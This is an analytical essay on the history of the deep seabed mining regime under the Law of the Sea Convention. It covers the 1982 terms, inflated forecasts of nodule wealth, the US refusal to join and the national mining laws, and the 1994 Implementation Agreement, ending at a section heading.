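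Suppose a Japanese company has surveyed 150,000 square kilometres of the Pacific and wants to mine nodules there. Japan sponsors the company, which pays a fee of $500,000. Its application must cover enough seabed for two mining operations. The company divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value, though not necessarily equal size, and gives the Authority all its data on both. The Authority then has 45 days to choose which part to reserve. Since the company cannot know which part it will keep, it has good reason to divide the area fairly, like a child who cuts a cake and lets a sibling choose. The Authority also gets a surveyed site for free. But it knows only what the company tells it, so the treaty allowed it another 45 days if it wanted an independent expert to check that the data were complete.

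A commission of experts next asks whether the company has the money and skill to do the work, and whether Japan's miners already hold too much of the seabed. Its recommendation goes to the Council, the Authority's executive body. The 36 seats there went to:

- four large consumers or importers of the minerals, including the largest consumer, a description meant to fit the United States;
- four of the largest investors in seabed mining;
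- four major exporters of the minerals, at least two of them developing states;
- six developing states with special interests, such as landlocked countries or those with large populations;
- eighteen states chosen to balance the world's regions.

Developing states could expect a majority of these seats, but a majority was not enough to reject the Japanese application. If the experts favoured it, the Council's approval was automatic unless a member objected in writing within fourteen days. If one did and conciliation failed, the Council could reject the application only by consensus, not counting Japan, so one friendly government could save it. This was the guaranteed access Kissinger had demanded. The Council also needed consensus to adopt rules on mining or sharing revenue, and other important decisions needed two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes. The Group of 77's principle of one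 state, one vote survived in the Assembly, where every member sat, but the Assembly could not approve mining contracts.

Once the company signs its contract, it owes $1 million a year until production begins. It must also supply its mining equipment and know-how to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" if the Enterprise asks for them and cannot buy anything equally good on the open market. A developing state that mines the reserved site can make the same request. This duty ends ten years after the Enterprise begins commercial production. Critics called this mandatory transfer, accurately enough, but the company would be paid for what it supplied.

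The company still could not start production without a production authorisation, which would be required for up to 25 years. The Authority could issue authorisations only under a ceiling tied to world demand for nickel. Suppose that demand stands at 600,000 tonnes when the controls begin and grows by 3 per cent a year. Seabed miners could together supply all the growth of the five years before mining starts, about 96,000 tonnes, and 60 per cent of the growth after that. In the first year of mining the ceiling would be about 108,000 tonnes. The treaty set aside 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise, which would leave roughly 70,000 for everyone else, not quite enough for two more mines of the same size. If two other companies were ahead in the queue, the Japanese company would have to wait despite its valid contract.

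Meanwhile, the Enterprise decides whether to mine the reserved site alone, mine it with a partner, or leave it to a developing state. Under the Convention, the Enterprise was to receive the full cost of its first mine, from exploration to the sale of the metal. Member states were to lend half the money without interest, in proportion to their shares of the UN budget, and to guarantee the Enterprise's borrowing for the other half. For up to ten years after starting production, the Enterprise would also be exempt from the charges that other miners owed.

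Fifteen years after commercial mining began anywhere in the Area, a review conference would examine the whole system. If it failed to agree within five years, three-quarters of the member states could adopt amendments, which would bind all members once three-quarters had ratified them. The Japanese company would keep its existing contract, but private companies that applied later might no longer have any right to mine.

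### Whether the coalition asked for too much

The conference adopted the Convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, which had demanded the vote, voted against the Convention, chiefly because of Part XI. Critics of the Group of 77 could therefore say that it had secured a treaty without the support of the country that mattered most. Some of them blamed ideology. Boleslaw Boczek, in a 1984 article that Galindo discusses, thought supporters of the New International Economic Order had put its aims ahead of their own national interests. Friedman and Williams blame the radicals and the mineral exporters for distorting what "could have been far more rational negotiations". Miles's account gives them some support, since he thought a failed conference followed by Western mining would have served the radicals as propaganda.

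The bargaining record does not fit this picture well. The group started by demanding that the Authority do all the mining, and ended by accepting private companies with a nearly automatic right to a contract. Most of the terms that offended the Reagan administration, including finance for the Enterprise, technology transfer and the review conference, had begun as American offers. The review clause is the hardest to defend, because it could bind a state to amendments it had refused. Some delegations proposed in 1982 that amendments should need ratification by every party, according to the United Nations record. The conference only raised the threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters. A government that objected could withdraw, but because everything was in a single treaty, it would lose its other treaty rights as well.

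Mann Borgese, who wanted a strong Authority, thought the coalition had made a different mistake. In 1978 she called the parallel system a dead end because companies would use up the available capital and technology on their own sites and leave the Enterprise with none. She preferred a plan that Nigeria had reintroduced in 1976 and Austria had developed. Every company would mine through a joint venture with the Authority, which would appoint at least half the board and supply at least half the capital, with the value of the nodules counted toward its share. This would have given developing states a say in each mine through the Authority, instead of a separate Enterprise that had to compete with the companies. It is doubtful that Western governments would have agreed, since they had firmly resisted an Authority that controlled access.

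The Group of 77 could offer mining companies secure title to a mine site, which they could not easily get elsewhere. Burn reported that all but one of the American, Canadian, European and Japanese companies interested in seabed mining preferred some treaty to none, because banks would not lend without assured rights. The offer became less valuable once Western governments began to pass their own mining laws in 1980. The Group of 77 responded by resisting further concessions. In 1982 it took two days to reject a long list of American amendments as a basis for talks. Eleven mostly Western delegations then drafted a compromise that would have required major concessions from the Group, including changes to technology transfer and the review conference. The American delegation refused to consider it, so the vote might have been the same even if the Group of 77 had been more flexible.

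On balance, the coalition won about as much as its leverage allowed, but it couldn't be sure of receiving all of it. The states that objected to the Enterprise were also expected to fund it. The United States paid a quarter of the UN's regular budget at the time, so if it stayed out of the treaty, a quarter of the planned loans and guarantees would be missing, and the Assembly could decide how to fill the gap only by consensus.

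## Bargaining over mineral wealth that nobody had yet mined

The 1982 treaty divided a speculative windfall, a gain whose size and date nobody knows while the parties negotiate. No company had mined nodules commercially, so delegates relied on forecasts, which changed a good deal between Pardo's speech and the final vote, mostly for the worse.

Pardo had told the UN General Assembly that after the First World War, Germany sent out a research ship, the *Meteor*, to see whether it could pay its reparations with gold from seawater. The gold turned out to be worth far less than it cost to extract. *Heavy Metal* adds that the chemist behind the scheme, Fritz Haber, had overestimated the concentration of gold a thousandfold. A little later in the speech, Pardo read out John Mero's figures for nodules.

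### Mero's tonnages and Pardo's billions

Mero had estimated how much metal the nodules of the Pacific contained and compared it with known reserves on land:

| Metal | Tons in Pacific nodules | Years of supply, nodules | Years of supply, land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 358 billion | 400,000 | 100 |
| Nickel | 14.7 billion | 150,000 | 100 |
| Copper | 7.9 billion | 6,000 | 40 |
| Cobalt | 5.2 billion | 200,000 | 40 |

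Pardo called the results astounding and the method conservative. But estimates of the nodules' total weight ranged from 90 billion to 1.7 trillion tons, and Mero's metal figures must be based on an estimate near the top of that range. The lowest estimate is only a quarter of the weight of the manganese Mero expected to find in the nodules. The years of supply are also doubtful. Pardo said they assumed world consumption in 1960, but 14.7 billion tons of nickel over 150,000 years is 98,000 tons a year, about what the United States alone was using.

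These errors matter less than the word "reserves". To a mining company, a reserve is ore that it can extract at a profit, and Mero had mostly counted metal lying on the ocean floor. He also estimated that a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for $28.50 and recover metal worth between $40 and $100, so the profit could be anywhere from $11.50 to $71.50 a ton. Mining would also push down the metal prices on which that profit depended. By Mero's own calculation, an operation large enough to supply all the nickel the United States used would also produce three times as much manganese as the country needed and twice as much cobalt. Pardo warned that nodules would put a ceiling on the prices of these metals, which would endanger the countries that exported them. The ceiling would also have limited what an international agency could earn.

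In the afternoon Pardo estimated that if the agency began work in 1970, by 1975 it would take in $6 billion a year and have at least $5 billion left for poor countries after expenses. Western governments were then giving between $6 billion and $7 billion a year in official aid. American consumer prices have risen about tenfold since 1967, so Pardo's $5 billion would be roughly $50 billion a year in today's money. The Seabed Authority has received no royalties, because nobody has yet mined the Area commercially. It collects fees from the states and companies exploring there, but these come to a few million dollars a year and go towards its running costs.

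Much of the gap comes from offshore oil and gas. Pardo's estimate assumed that national jurisdiction would end at a depth of 200 metres or twelve miles from the coast, which would have left the agency a great deal of oil and gas to tax. Coastal states were already claiming more than that. In March 1970 Pardo told the Sea-Bed Committee that, once governments had fixed the limits of the continental shelf, few minerals worth mining apart from nodules were likely to remain for an international regime. By about 1973 forecasts for nodule revenue over the next decade went no higher than $200 million a year, not much more than the planned authority would cost to run. Expected revenue had therefore fallen to at most a twenty-fifth of Pardo's figure before the conference began its substantive work.

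### What the experts expected in the 1970s

*Exploiting the Resources of the Seabed* (Doumani, 1971), a report for the US Congress, found that by 1968 the UN's seabed committee had already tempered its hopes of "early and large returns". A year later its economic subcommittee found little progress in mining techniques, although offshore oil technology was advancing fast.

Others remained enthusiastic. According to Buttigieg, an American delegate had told a UN committee in 1965 that the supply of deep-sea minerals was "virtually endless". In the 1970s, Senator Lee Metcalf promoted the deep sea as a new frontier and an alternative to mining on land (Carboex 2025, *The United States, manganese nodules and the remaking of the deep seabed*). Pardo was more optimistic about when mining would begin than about the agency's share. In August 1972 he predicted that commercial mining far from the coast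 would begin within the decade, that people would settle permanently in the oceans in the 1980s, and that in the 1990s no state could prosper without access to ocean resources.

Engineers had some grounds for confidence. In 1970 the American company Deepsea Ventures tested a system that used compressed air to lift nodules up a pipe from the Blake Plateau, off the south-eastern United States (Carboex, 2024, *Dreams of Optimizing the Ocean*). But the test site was only about 800 metres deep, while the richest fields in the Pacific lie under 4,000 to 6,000 metres of water.

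The most influential economic forecast came from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by the lawyer Daniel Nyhart. Its 1978 computer model simulated a mine producing three million tons of nodules a year. The user could change the price of nickel, the cost of a ship or the fees owed to the Authority, and see the effect on the investor's profit. In the standard case, the mine cost roughly half a billion dollars to build and earned about 18 per cent a year. *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (1982) put the fixed capital for a mine of the same size at about $1 billion and the gross investment at almost $1.5 billion. Inflation explains only part of the increase. Texas A&M Sea Grant (1985) was still testing how changes in output and in the location of the processing plant affected the rate of return.

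### The Glomar Explorer

The *Glomar Explorer*, the best-known mining ship of the period, was really built for the CIA to raise a Soviet submarine. The submarine, which carried nuclear missiles, had sunk in the Pacific in 1968, in about 5,000 metres of water. The CIA needed an explanation for keeping a very large vessel over one spot for weeks, so the industrialist Howard Hughes lent his name to the project, and the public heard that he was building the ship to collect manganese nodules. The ship brought up part of the submarine in the summer of 1974, while delegates in Caracas were debating who should control seabed mining. American newspapers exposed the operation early the next year.

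Until then, Hughes appeared to be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on seabed mining, which must have made forecasts that mining was close more believable, though nobody can say by how much. The cover story did not create the industry, however. Deepsea Ventures had run its test before the *Glomar Explorer* was afloat, and two of the four large consortia formed after newspapers had revealed the ship's purpose. One of these, led by the aerospace company Lockheed, leased the *Glomar Explorer* in 1978 and used it to test real mining equipment.

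### What the consortia found

The four consortia let American, Canadian, European and Japanese companies, including Kennecott, US Steel, Inco and Shell, spread the risk and share the cost of surveys and trials. In 1978 the group led by Inco lifted about 800 tonnes of nodules from more than 5,000 metres down, which showed that the method worked. A commercial mine the size of the one in the MIT model would have needed to lift that much roughly every two hours for at least twenty years. *A Technical Basis For The Development Of Deep Ocean Mining Regulations* (Grote, 1979) still described the industry as "pre-commercial".

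Falling metal prices then made seabed mining less attractive. The price of cobalt had more than tripled in 1978 and early 1979, after rebels invaded the province of Zaire that produced much of the world's supply, which made nodules look like a strategic necessity. By the end of 1982, cobalt had lost most of that gain. Copper and nickel were also cheap during the recession of the early 1980s, and mining companies had new deposits to develop on land. By then the consortia had spent more than half a billion dollars in total. They cut their budgets, dismissed most of their staff and stopped preparing to mine.

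The legal dispute gave the mining consortia another reason to stop, but prices seem to have mattered more. Several of the companies could have obtained licences under national laws by the mid-1980s, but no one built a mine. The consortia did not return even when nickel prices nearly tripled in 1988.

### Whether uncertainty helped

In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people agree on rules more easily when they cannot tell how the rules will affect them. A player who has not yet seen the cards has no reason to favour rules that reward a particular hand. On this view, governments should agree on how to divide a windfall before they know its size.

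Some of the seabed record supports this. The 1970 Declaration passed without a negative vote when nobody knew how large the Area would be or what it would earn. States behaved differently when they knew what was at stake. Coastal governments could see the value of offshore oil and fish and took both for themselves, but they left the nodules, whose value nobody could establish, to mankind. The two-site rule for mining applications worked on a similar principle.

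The MIT model helped negotiators agree even though its central forecast was wrong. Roger Fisher and William Ury, who taught negotiation at Harvard, tell the story in *Getting to Yes* (1981). India, speaking for developing countries, proposed that companies pay $60 million for each site before they started mining. The United States wanted no initial fee. When the Indian delegate asked how this fee would work out in the model, he learned that paying it about five years before a mine had any income would make mining almost impossible, and he agreed to reconsider. The Americans, who had got most of their information from mining companies, learned that companies could afford a smaller fee, and they changed their position too. Both sides could accept the model partly because neither had accounts from a working mine that might contradict it.

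But Buchanan and Tullock's argument requires people to be uncertain about their own position, and most governments at the conference were not. Perhaps half a dozen countries and a dozen companies had the means to mine nodules, and everyone knew which they were. The metal exporters knew that new supplies could only hurt them. The size and date of the windfall were uncertain, but the likely winners and losers were fairly obvious.

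### Whether inflated hopes did harm

The opposite argument is that large forecasts make negotiators stubborn and lead them to write expensive rules for an industry that may never exist. According to the United Nations record, one delegate at Caracas in 1974 suggested a special body to distribute seabed profits when there were no profits and no agreement on who would do the mining. The treaty's production ceiling has never limited any mine's output, and the fifteen-year wait for its review conference has not started.

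Nandan and colleagues point out that these rules, in the original Part XI, kept industrialised states out of the whole Convention for more than a decade, including its parts on navigation, fishing and pollution. A speaker reviewing the conference's 1979 session had already admitted that the seabed committee was writing rules "on the basis of assumptions which might prove to be wrong".

In 1970, Pardo had called it "highly undesirable" to put detailed terms for nodule mining into a treaty, because nobody had mined nodules and treaties are slow to amend. He wanted the treaty to create a balanced body with wide powers and let it write the rules later. Grote similarly advised the US government in 1979 to let regulation develop alongside the industry.

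Inflated hopes only partly explain why the conference ignored this advice, since positions hardly changed as the forecasts fell. Mann Borgese's introduction to Pardo's papers suggests another reason. At Caracas, a small group of rich countries wanted an elaborate mining code in the treaty, while most developing countries preferred general principles. The rich countries expected to be outvoted in the new Authority, so they wanted their companies' rights fixed in advance. The mineral exporters had a similar motive for wanting firm limits on output. Distrust produced much of the detail, and uncertainty made it worse, since each side had to guard against outcomes it could not rule out.

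The seabed record therefore supports the second argument better than the first, but mainly where the treaty fixed quantities and obligations in advance. Governments that knew almost nothing about the windfall could still agree that nobody should own the seabed and that poor countries should benefit. Problems arose when they tried to specify how much nickel miners could produce in the 1990s.

### The battery forecasts

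Electric cars have revived hopes of mining nodules, because many of their batteries contain nickel, cobalt and manganese. In 2021 the International Energy Agency projected that, with strong climate policies, clean energy would use about 19 times as much nickel and 21 times as much cobalt in 2040 as in 2020. It warned that cobalt demand might grow anywhere from sixfold to thirtyfold, depending on climate policy and which batteries manufacturers chose.

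Manufacturers have since moved quickly to lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no nickel or cobalt and by 2024 supplied nearly half the market for electric cars. Indonesia expanded its mines until it produced more than half the world's nickel, and the average nickel price fell by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025. The price of cobalt rose in 2025 after the Democratic Republic of the Congo, formerly Zaire, restricted exports. The rise resembled the shock of 1978, and it shows why governments still want a second source even when the long-term price is discouraging.

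Present forecasts have a firmer basis than Mero's in two respects. Drivers already buy millions of electric cars a year, and geologists have surveyed the best nodule fields in far more detail. The Wikipedia article *Deep sea mining* gives a figure of over 21 billion tonnes of nodules for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the main field between Hawaii and Mexico. That is a small fraction of the 1.7 trillion tons once suggested for the whole Pacific.

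Forecasts of profit remain much less reliable than forecasts of demand. *An Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of Mining Deepsea Minerals*, a study for the Pacific islands, had to use hypothetical mines because no real ones existed. In 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that hopes to mine nodules, valued its first project at $5.5 billion, a figure that depends heavily on future metal prices. Large-scale mining could itself lower those prices, as Pardo warned in 1967. The environmental group WWF makes the same point in *An Investigation into Deep seabed mining and minerals* (2020), and worries mainly that cheaper metal would discourage recycling.

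## The choice to stay out: US refusal, national mining laws and the 1994 agreement

The Seabed Authority can collect royalties only from companies that mine, and in 1982 the companies able to mine came from a handful of countries. If those countries stayed out, the Authority would have nobody to charge and very little money for its staff. It would also have no way to stop an outsider from mining, because it has no ships and the Convention gives it no power over a company whose government never joined.

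A mining company also depended on foreign governments, because only they could keep their own companies off its site. In the 1980s the United States and its allies tried to assure one another, without the Convention, that they would do so.

### The American law of 1980

President Carter signed the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* on 28 June 1980, while the conference was still negotiating. In it, Congress found that the United States depended on foreign suppliers for certain minerals, that nodules could replace those supplies only after many years of heavy investment, and that legal uncertainty was likely to deter investors.

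The Act rests on the position the United States took in 1974 that mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or laying cables, which anyone may exercise with reasonable regard for other users. Because a state may regulate its own citizens and ships wherever they are, the United States could license American miners without claiming any of the seabed.

To explore or mine the deep seabed, an American company needs a licence or permit from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, an equivalent from a "reciprocating state" with a compatible law, or authority under a treaty that binds the United States. An exploration licence normally entitles its holder to a mining permit later, and the permit lets the company own and sell what it recovers. But these rights exclude only other Americans and the nationals of reciprocating states. A Soviet ship could have mined the same site without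 breaking American law, and the Secretary of State could only have sought a peaceful settlement. The weakness of treating mining as a freedom of the high seas is that everybody has that freedom, so no state alone can grant exclusive rights to a site.

Congress described the law as a stopgap until a treaty took effect. The law barred commercial mining before 1988 and taxed miners to finance a trust fund from which the United States could pay its contributions under a seabed treaty. If no treaty bound the country within ten years, Congress could spend the money on anything. The law also gives investors no right to compensation if a treaty later reduces the value of their mines.

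### What the Reagan administration objected to

The Reagan administration began a review of the whole draft treaty in March 1981, and the seabed talks made little progress for the rest of the year. In January 1982 Reagan promised to support ratification if the treaty met six conditions, which the Reagan Library (1982) has published. He wanted a treaty that would:

- not discourage seabed mining;
- guarantee access for qualified companies, present and future, and keep the Enterprise from monopolising the minerals;
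- give states a say that reflected their interests and financial contributions;
- bind no state to an amendment it had not approved;
- set no undesirable precedents for other international organisations;
- be likely to pass the Senate, which ruled out compulsory technology transfer and money for national liberation movements, such as the Palestine Liberation Organization.

The condition on amendments was the strongest, because of the powers of the review conference. The complaint about access was weaker, since qualified companies already had a nearly automatic right to a contract, though not to start production at once.

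The condition on precedents mostly concerned other negotiations. Buderi and Caron (1985) suggest in *Perspectives on U.S. Policy Toward the Law of the Sea* that Reagan expected seabed concessions to harden other countries' demands in later talks. They also argue that the administration saw no need to compromise because it thought it could have the treaty's benefits without its burdens. Reagan's later conduct fits this reading. In July 1982 he announced that the United States would not sign, but praised the articles on navigation and overflight. In March 1983 he said the country would follow those articles anyway and claimed a 200-mile exclusive economic zone. Delegates had designed the package deal to prevent countries from picking only the parts of the treaty they liked.

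Only Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting against the Convention in April 1982, and their reasons had little to do with nodules. In his July statement (Reagan Library, 1982), Reagan pointed out that the countries voting no or abstaining accounted for more than 60 per cent of both the world's gross national product and contributions to the United Nations. These figures exaggerate support for his position because they include the Soviet bloc. As Nandan and colleagues explain, those governments abstained because they thought a resolution on early investors favoured Western companies, and most signed the Convention that December. France and Japan, which both had mining interests, voted for it. West Germany and Britain abstained and did not sign.

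A White House paper in the Reagan Library concluded that the final text met none of Reagan's seabed objectives. That verdict is harsh, because the conference had addressed two of the administration's complaints. In 1981 the administration objected that the United States had no guaranteed seat on the Council and that the draft did not protect companies' existing investments. By April 1982 the conference had reserved a seat for the largest consumer of the minerals and adopted a resolution to protect early investors.

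Reagan also conceded in July that world demand did not justify mining the seabed and that it was unclear when demand would. The United States therefore gave up no income by staying out.

### Licences outside the Convention

Five other governments passed mining laws: West Germany in 1980, Britain and France in 1981, Japan in 1982 and Italy in 1985. All six countries called their laws interim measures, disclaimed sovereignty over the seabed and said they still wanted a treaty based on common heritage. The laws required companies to keep investing in exploration and to pay levies, much lower than the Convention's, into funds to be shared with other countries. They did not require companies to give up a second site, limit their output or transfer technology.

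In 1982 France, West Germany, Britain and the United States agreed on a way to settle overlapping claims. Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands joined them in a wider arrangement in 1984. Each government promised not to license a site that another had already licensed, which gave companies some of the security that a national law could not provide.

France and Japan belonged to both systems. They passed their own laws, but also signed the Convention and sponsored sites under its resolution letting "pioneer investors" reserve an area before the Authority existed. India and the Soviet Union also reserved sites this way, as did China, South Korea and a mainly eastern European consortium later. The four large consortia based in the United States qualified as pioneer investors but never registered. The two systems came into open conflict when some of these four received national licences for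 areas that pioneer investors had claimed, though no mine ever operated under either system.

### The Group of 77's legal reply

In 1979, with several of these laws in preparation, the Group of 77 asked twelve lawyers from its member states for an opinion. *A Note on Some Diverse Meanings of "The Common Heritage of Mankind"* (Goldie, 1983) quotes their answer at length. The lawyers argued that the principles of the 1970 Declaration were already binding custom. None of the 14 states that abstained had formally objected, and several had since expressed support. The Group concluded that a national law could not create a right to mine the seabed.

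Other critics made the point in terms of property. In 1976 an Asian and African committee of legal advisers described the Area's resources as "the joint undivided ownership of all nations". On this view, no country could license a mine without the consent of the others. Nigeria's attorney general, Richard Akinjide, warned in December 1982 that neither national laws nor a "mini-treaty" among the mining states could give good title. Even Canada, a close American ally, called the 1980 Act "unnecessary, undesirable, unjustifiable and untimely".

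Goldie replied that a vote for a declaration does not make its contents law. Several governments had narrowed the text considerably when they explained their votes. Custom also needs a settled practice, as the International Court of Justice held in 1969, and in 1980 the states most involved in seabed mining had none. The Group could not rely on the 1969 moratorium resolution either, since no major maritime state had voted for it.

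Goldie has the better argument on the law as it stood in 1980. The Declaration left the terms of mining to a future treaty, so a vote for it could hardly prove that those terms already existed. The Group's warning about title was more effective, because doubt about title would be enough to deter a bank from lending. In August 1985 the Preparatory Commission, which governments had set up to draft the Authority's rules, declared that the Convention's regime was the only lawful one and that it would not recognise claims made outside that regime.

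### What changed by 1994

By 1989 forty-two states had ratified the Convention. All of them except Iceland were developing countries, and together they paid about 4 per cent of the UN budget. The Convention was to take effect a year after the sixtieth ratification, so its supporters were close to creating an Authority that they could not afford. The Authority would also have to regulate companies whose governments did not accept it.

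Private investment in nodules had almost stopped, and metal prices gave companies little reason to resume it. The Preparatory Commission had already decided to plan for a smaller secretariat and to keep the Enterprise out of direct mining until it could cover its costs. The Soviet bloc was breaking up, and many developing countries were selling state companies and seeking foreign investment, so a state-funded international mining company had fewer defenders than in the 1970s. In September 1989 the Group of 77's chairman, Mumba Kapumpa of Zambia, signalled that the Group was ready to discuss the disputed terms. Zambia was one of the exporters that had wanted limits on seabed output.

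The following year the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, wrote to the American, British and West German governments to propose talks. Britain and West Germany were willing, but the American Secretary of State, James Baker, refused to join wider talks until he was confident they would lead to "constructive market-oriented results". Fifteen rounds of informal consultations followed between July 1990 and June 1994, at first among about thirty governments and later open to all. Nobody kept an official record. The delegates listed nine problems, which closely resembled the American complaints of 1981 with the environment added. They soon dropped the environment from the list because they no longer disagreed about it.

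In August 1993 an unsigned draft began to circulate, known as the "Boat Paper" after the picture on its cover. A small group chaired by Satya Nandan had written it at Fiji's mission. The group included delegates from the United States, Britain and Germany as well as Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia. The draft became the basis of the final agreement.

Delegates had to change a treaty that was not yet in force, and neither the Convention nor general treaty law set out a way to do this. They wrote a second treaty that would prevail wherever the two conflicted. Any state that ratified the Convention afterwards would automatically accept the changes. A state that had ratified earlier could sign under a simplified procedure and would be bound after a year unless it objected. Governments could also apply the new terms provisionally from 16 November 1994, the day the Convention took effect,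 so that the original regime would never operate.

The General Assembly adopted the Agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none. Seven states abstained, including Russia, Peru and Venezuela. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* listed 153 parties in 2025, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* records two more since then, Kyrgyzstan and Cambodia. About seventeen members of the Authority ratified the Convention before the Agreement existed and have never formally accepted the changes, but the Authority still applies the new terms in its work with them.

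### The new terms beside the old

The Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) gives the full text of the agreement. The agreement mostly lists, by number, articles of the Convention that do not apply and replaces them with shorter rules.

| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise funding | Members lend half the cost of the first mine and guarantee loans for the rest | Members owe nothing; the Enterprise must start with joint ventures |
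| Technology | Miners must supply it on commercial terms if the Enterprise cannot buy an equivalent | The Enterprise buys on the open market or finds a partner |
| Output | Ceiling tied to world nickel demand | No ceiling; trade rules forbid most subsidies |
| Council votes | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Two-thirds if consensus fails, with a veto for each chamber; consensus still required for some subjects |
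| Review | Conference fifteen years after mining begins | No conference; the Assembly may review the system if the Council recommends it |
| Application fee | $500,000 | $250,000 for exploration or for mining |
| Annual fee | $1 million from the signing of the contract | Due only once production begins, in an amount set by the Council |

Under the 1994 agreement, the hypothetical Japanese company from the 1982 example would pay $250,000 for a fifteen-year exploration contract and have to assess the likely environmental effects in its application. It would still have to offer two sites and let the Authority keep one. If metal prices were too low for mining when the contract ended, it could ask for extensions of up to five years at a time, whereas under the 1982 terms each year of delay would have cost it $1 million.

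The **Enterprise** exists only as a set of duties that the Authority's secretariat performs, such as following metal markets and studying possible joint ventures. The Council must consider making it independent once it approves someone else's mine or receives a proposal for a joint venture with the Enterprise. The Enterprise must then follow the same rules as other miners. The Japanese company that gave up the reserved site has the first right to become the Enterprise's partner there. If the Enterprise has not applied to work the site within fifteen years of becoming independent or of the site being reserved, whichever is later, the company may apply for the site itself, provided it offers the Enterprise a partnership in good faith.

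Miners no longer have to sell their technology. If the Enterprise or a developing state cannot obtain it on the market, the Authority may ask miners and their governments to help. The governments promise to cooperate, but the buyer must pay a commercial price and respect patents.

Mineral exporters lost the production limit and received two weaker protections. First, the Agreement applies international trade rules to seabed mining, which restrict the subsidies a government can use to help its miners undercut a copper mine in Zambia. It also bans preferential market access for seabed minerals. Second, if seabed mining still seriously damages a developing country's exports, the country can seek help from an assistance fund. But the Authority can pay into this fund only from miners' payments and donations, and only after covering its running costs.

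**Voting** changed the most. The Council kept its 36 seats, but the four consumers, the four investors and the four exporters each became a chamber, and the developing states in the other seats formed a fourth. When consensus fails, most important decisions need two-thirds of the votes and fail if a majority of any chamber opposes them. Three of the four investor states can therefore block a decision that all 33 other members support. Developing states can also block decisions, but only with a majority of a much larger chamber.

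The rule on rejecting a mining application changed less than this suggests. The Council can now reject an application that the experts recommended only with two-thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber, so two votes in a chamber of four can block a rejection. Under the 1982 rule one vote was enough, but it could not be the sponsor's, whereas the sponsor may now cast one of the two. If the Council does not act within the time allowed, normally 60 days, the application succeeds.

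The Agreement also reserves a consumer seat for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, a description that will always fit the United States, even if China's economy overtakes it. A new Finance Committee, which decides important questions by consensus, must include the five largest contributors to the Authority's budget until the Authority can fund itself. The Assembly still gives each member one vote, but it must base its decisions on the Council's recommendations in any matter the two bodies share. If it disagrees, it can only send the matter back to the Council.

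Without the review conference, amendments follow the Convention's ordinary procedure. Under Article 161, the Council must adopt amendments to Part XI by consensus, so any member can block an amendment. An adopted amendment can still bind every party once three-quarters of them have ratified it.

The Convention itself fixed the payments a miner would owe. The Agreement leaves the rates to later rules and requires only that they be fair, simple and within the range that mines on land pay. If a state asks for rules on commercial mining because one of its companies intends to apply, the Agreement gives the Council two years to complete them. After that, the Council must consider a pending application even if the rules are unfinished.

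### Whether the Agreement gutted the principle

The 1994 Agreement did not change the core articles. The Area is still the common heritage of mankind, nobody may appropriate it, and the Authority must share its revenue equitably. Companies from member states still need a contract from the Authority and must offer it a second site. The Council still needs consensus to recommend rules on sharing revenue, and this requirement protects poor members as well as rich ones. The Agreement also puts more emphasis on environmental damage than the original text did.

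Critics can answer that these are mostly the parts that required little from industrialised states. The Group of 77 ended up with something close to the modest licensing office it had opposed in 1970. Poor countries kept a claim to future revenue, but lost guaranteed finance for their own mining company and most of their power to outvote rich countries. They even gave up the limits on output, which would not have directly cost Western governments any money.

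Nandan and colleagues argue that the Agreement made near-universal membership possible. Nandan was defending his own work, but the record supports him on this point. Germany joined the Convention in October 1994, France, China and Japan in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997.

The concessions also look smaller beside what the 1982 terms would have delivered without those countries. If a first mine cost almost $1.5 billion, as *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* estimated, members' loans to the Enterprise would have come to about $750 million, of which the forty-two states that had ratified by 1989 would have owed about $30 million. Developing states have also lost nothing so far by giving up the production ceiling and the review conference, because both depended on commercial mining.

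The change in voting was a real loss because it has applied since the Authority's first day. On balance, the Agreement saved the regime, as Nandan argues, but the critics are right that it gave up much of the shared control the Group of 77 had spent a decade negotiating. The Group probably could not have kept that control and still brought in the states with the money and ships.

### The state that obtained the changes and did not join

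The Agreement met most of Reagan's conditions. It removed the output limit and compulsory technology transfer, gave investor states a veto and reserved a Council seat for the United States. It left two complaints at least partly unresolved. An amendment could still bind the United States without the Senate's consent, though only if the country failed to use its Council seat to stop it. Coastal states would also still owe payments on oil and minerals from the continental shelf beyond 200 miles, because the Agreement covers only the Area.

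The United States signed the Agreement in July 1994, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the Convention that October. Approval requires two-thirds of the senators voting. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee for most of the next seven years, refused to hold hearings. The committee endorsed the treaty unanimously in 2004 and by 17 votes to 4 in 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block approval.

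Some opponents deny that the changes would have satisfied Reagan. *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* (Groves 2007), written for the Heritage Foundation, describes Reagan's January 1982 statement as announcing an intention to reject the treaty. But in that statement Reagan promised to return to the negotiations and to support ratification if they met his conditions.

Another argument is that the United States does not need the treaty, because American companies already have the right to mine as a freedom of the high seas. UNCLOS Debate presents this case in *Under 1980 DSMHRA Act, US citizens and corporations are free to mine*. But the weak point of the 1980 Act has become more serious. All seven allies of 1984 are now parties to the Convention, so an American licence protects a site against hardly anyone except other Americans.

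The stated aim of the United Nations resolution that adopted the Agreement was universal participation. In return for its concessions, the Group of 77 had asked for some assurance that mining states would join. The Agreement therefore could not fully take effect until it had forty parties, including seven states with early seabed investments, at least five of them developed. It did not name the seven, and by July 1996 enough such states had joined for it to enter into force without the United States. It has no clause that restores the 1982 terms if the United States stays out.

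## Sponsorship: small states and the companies they vouch for

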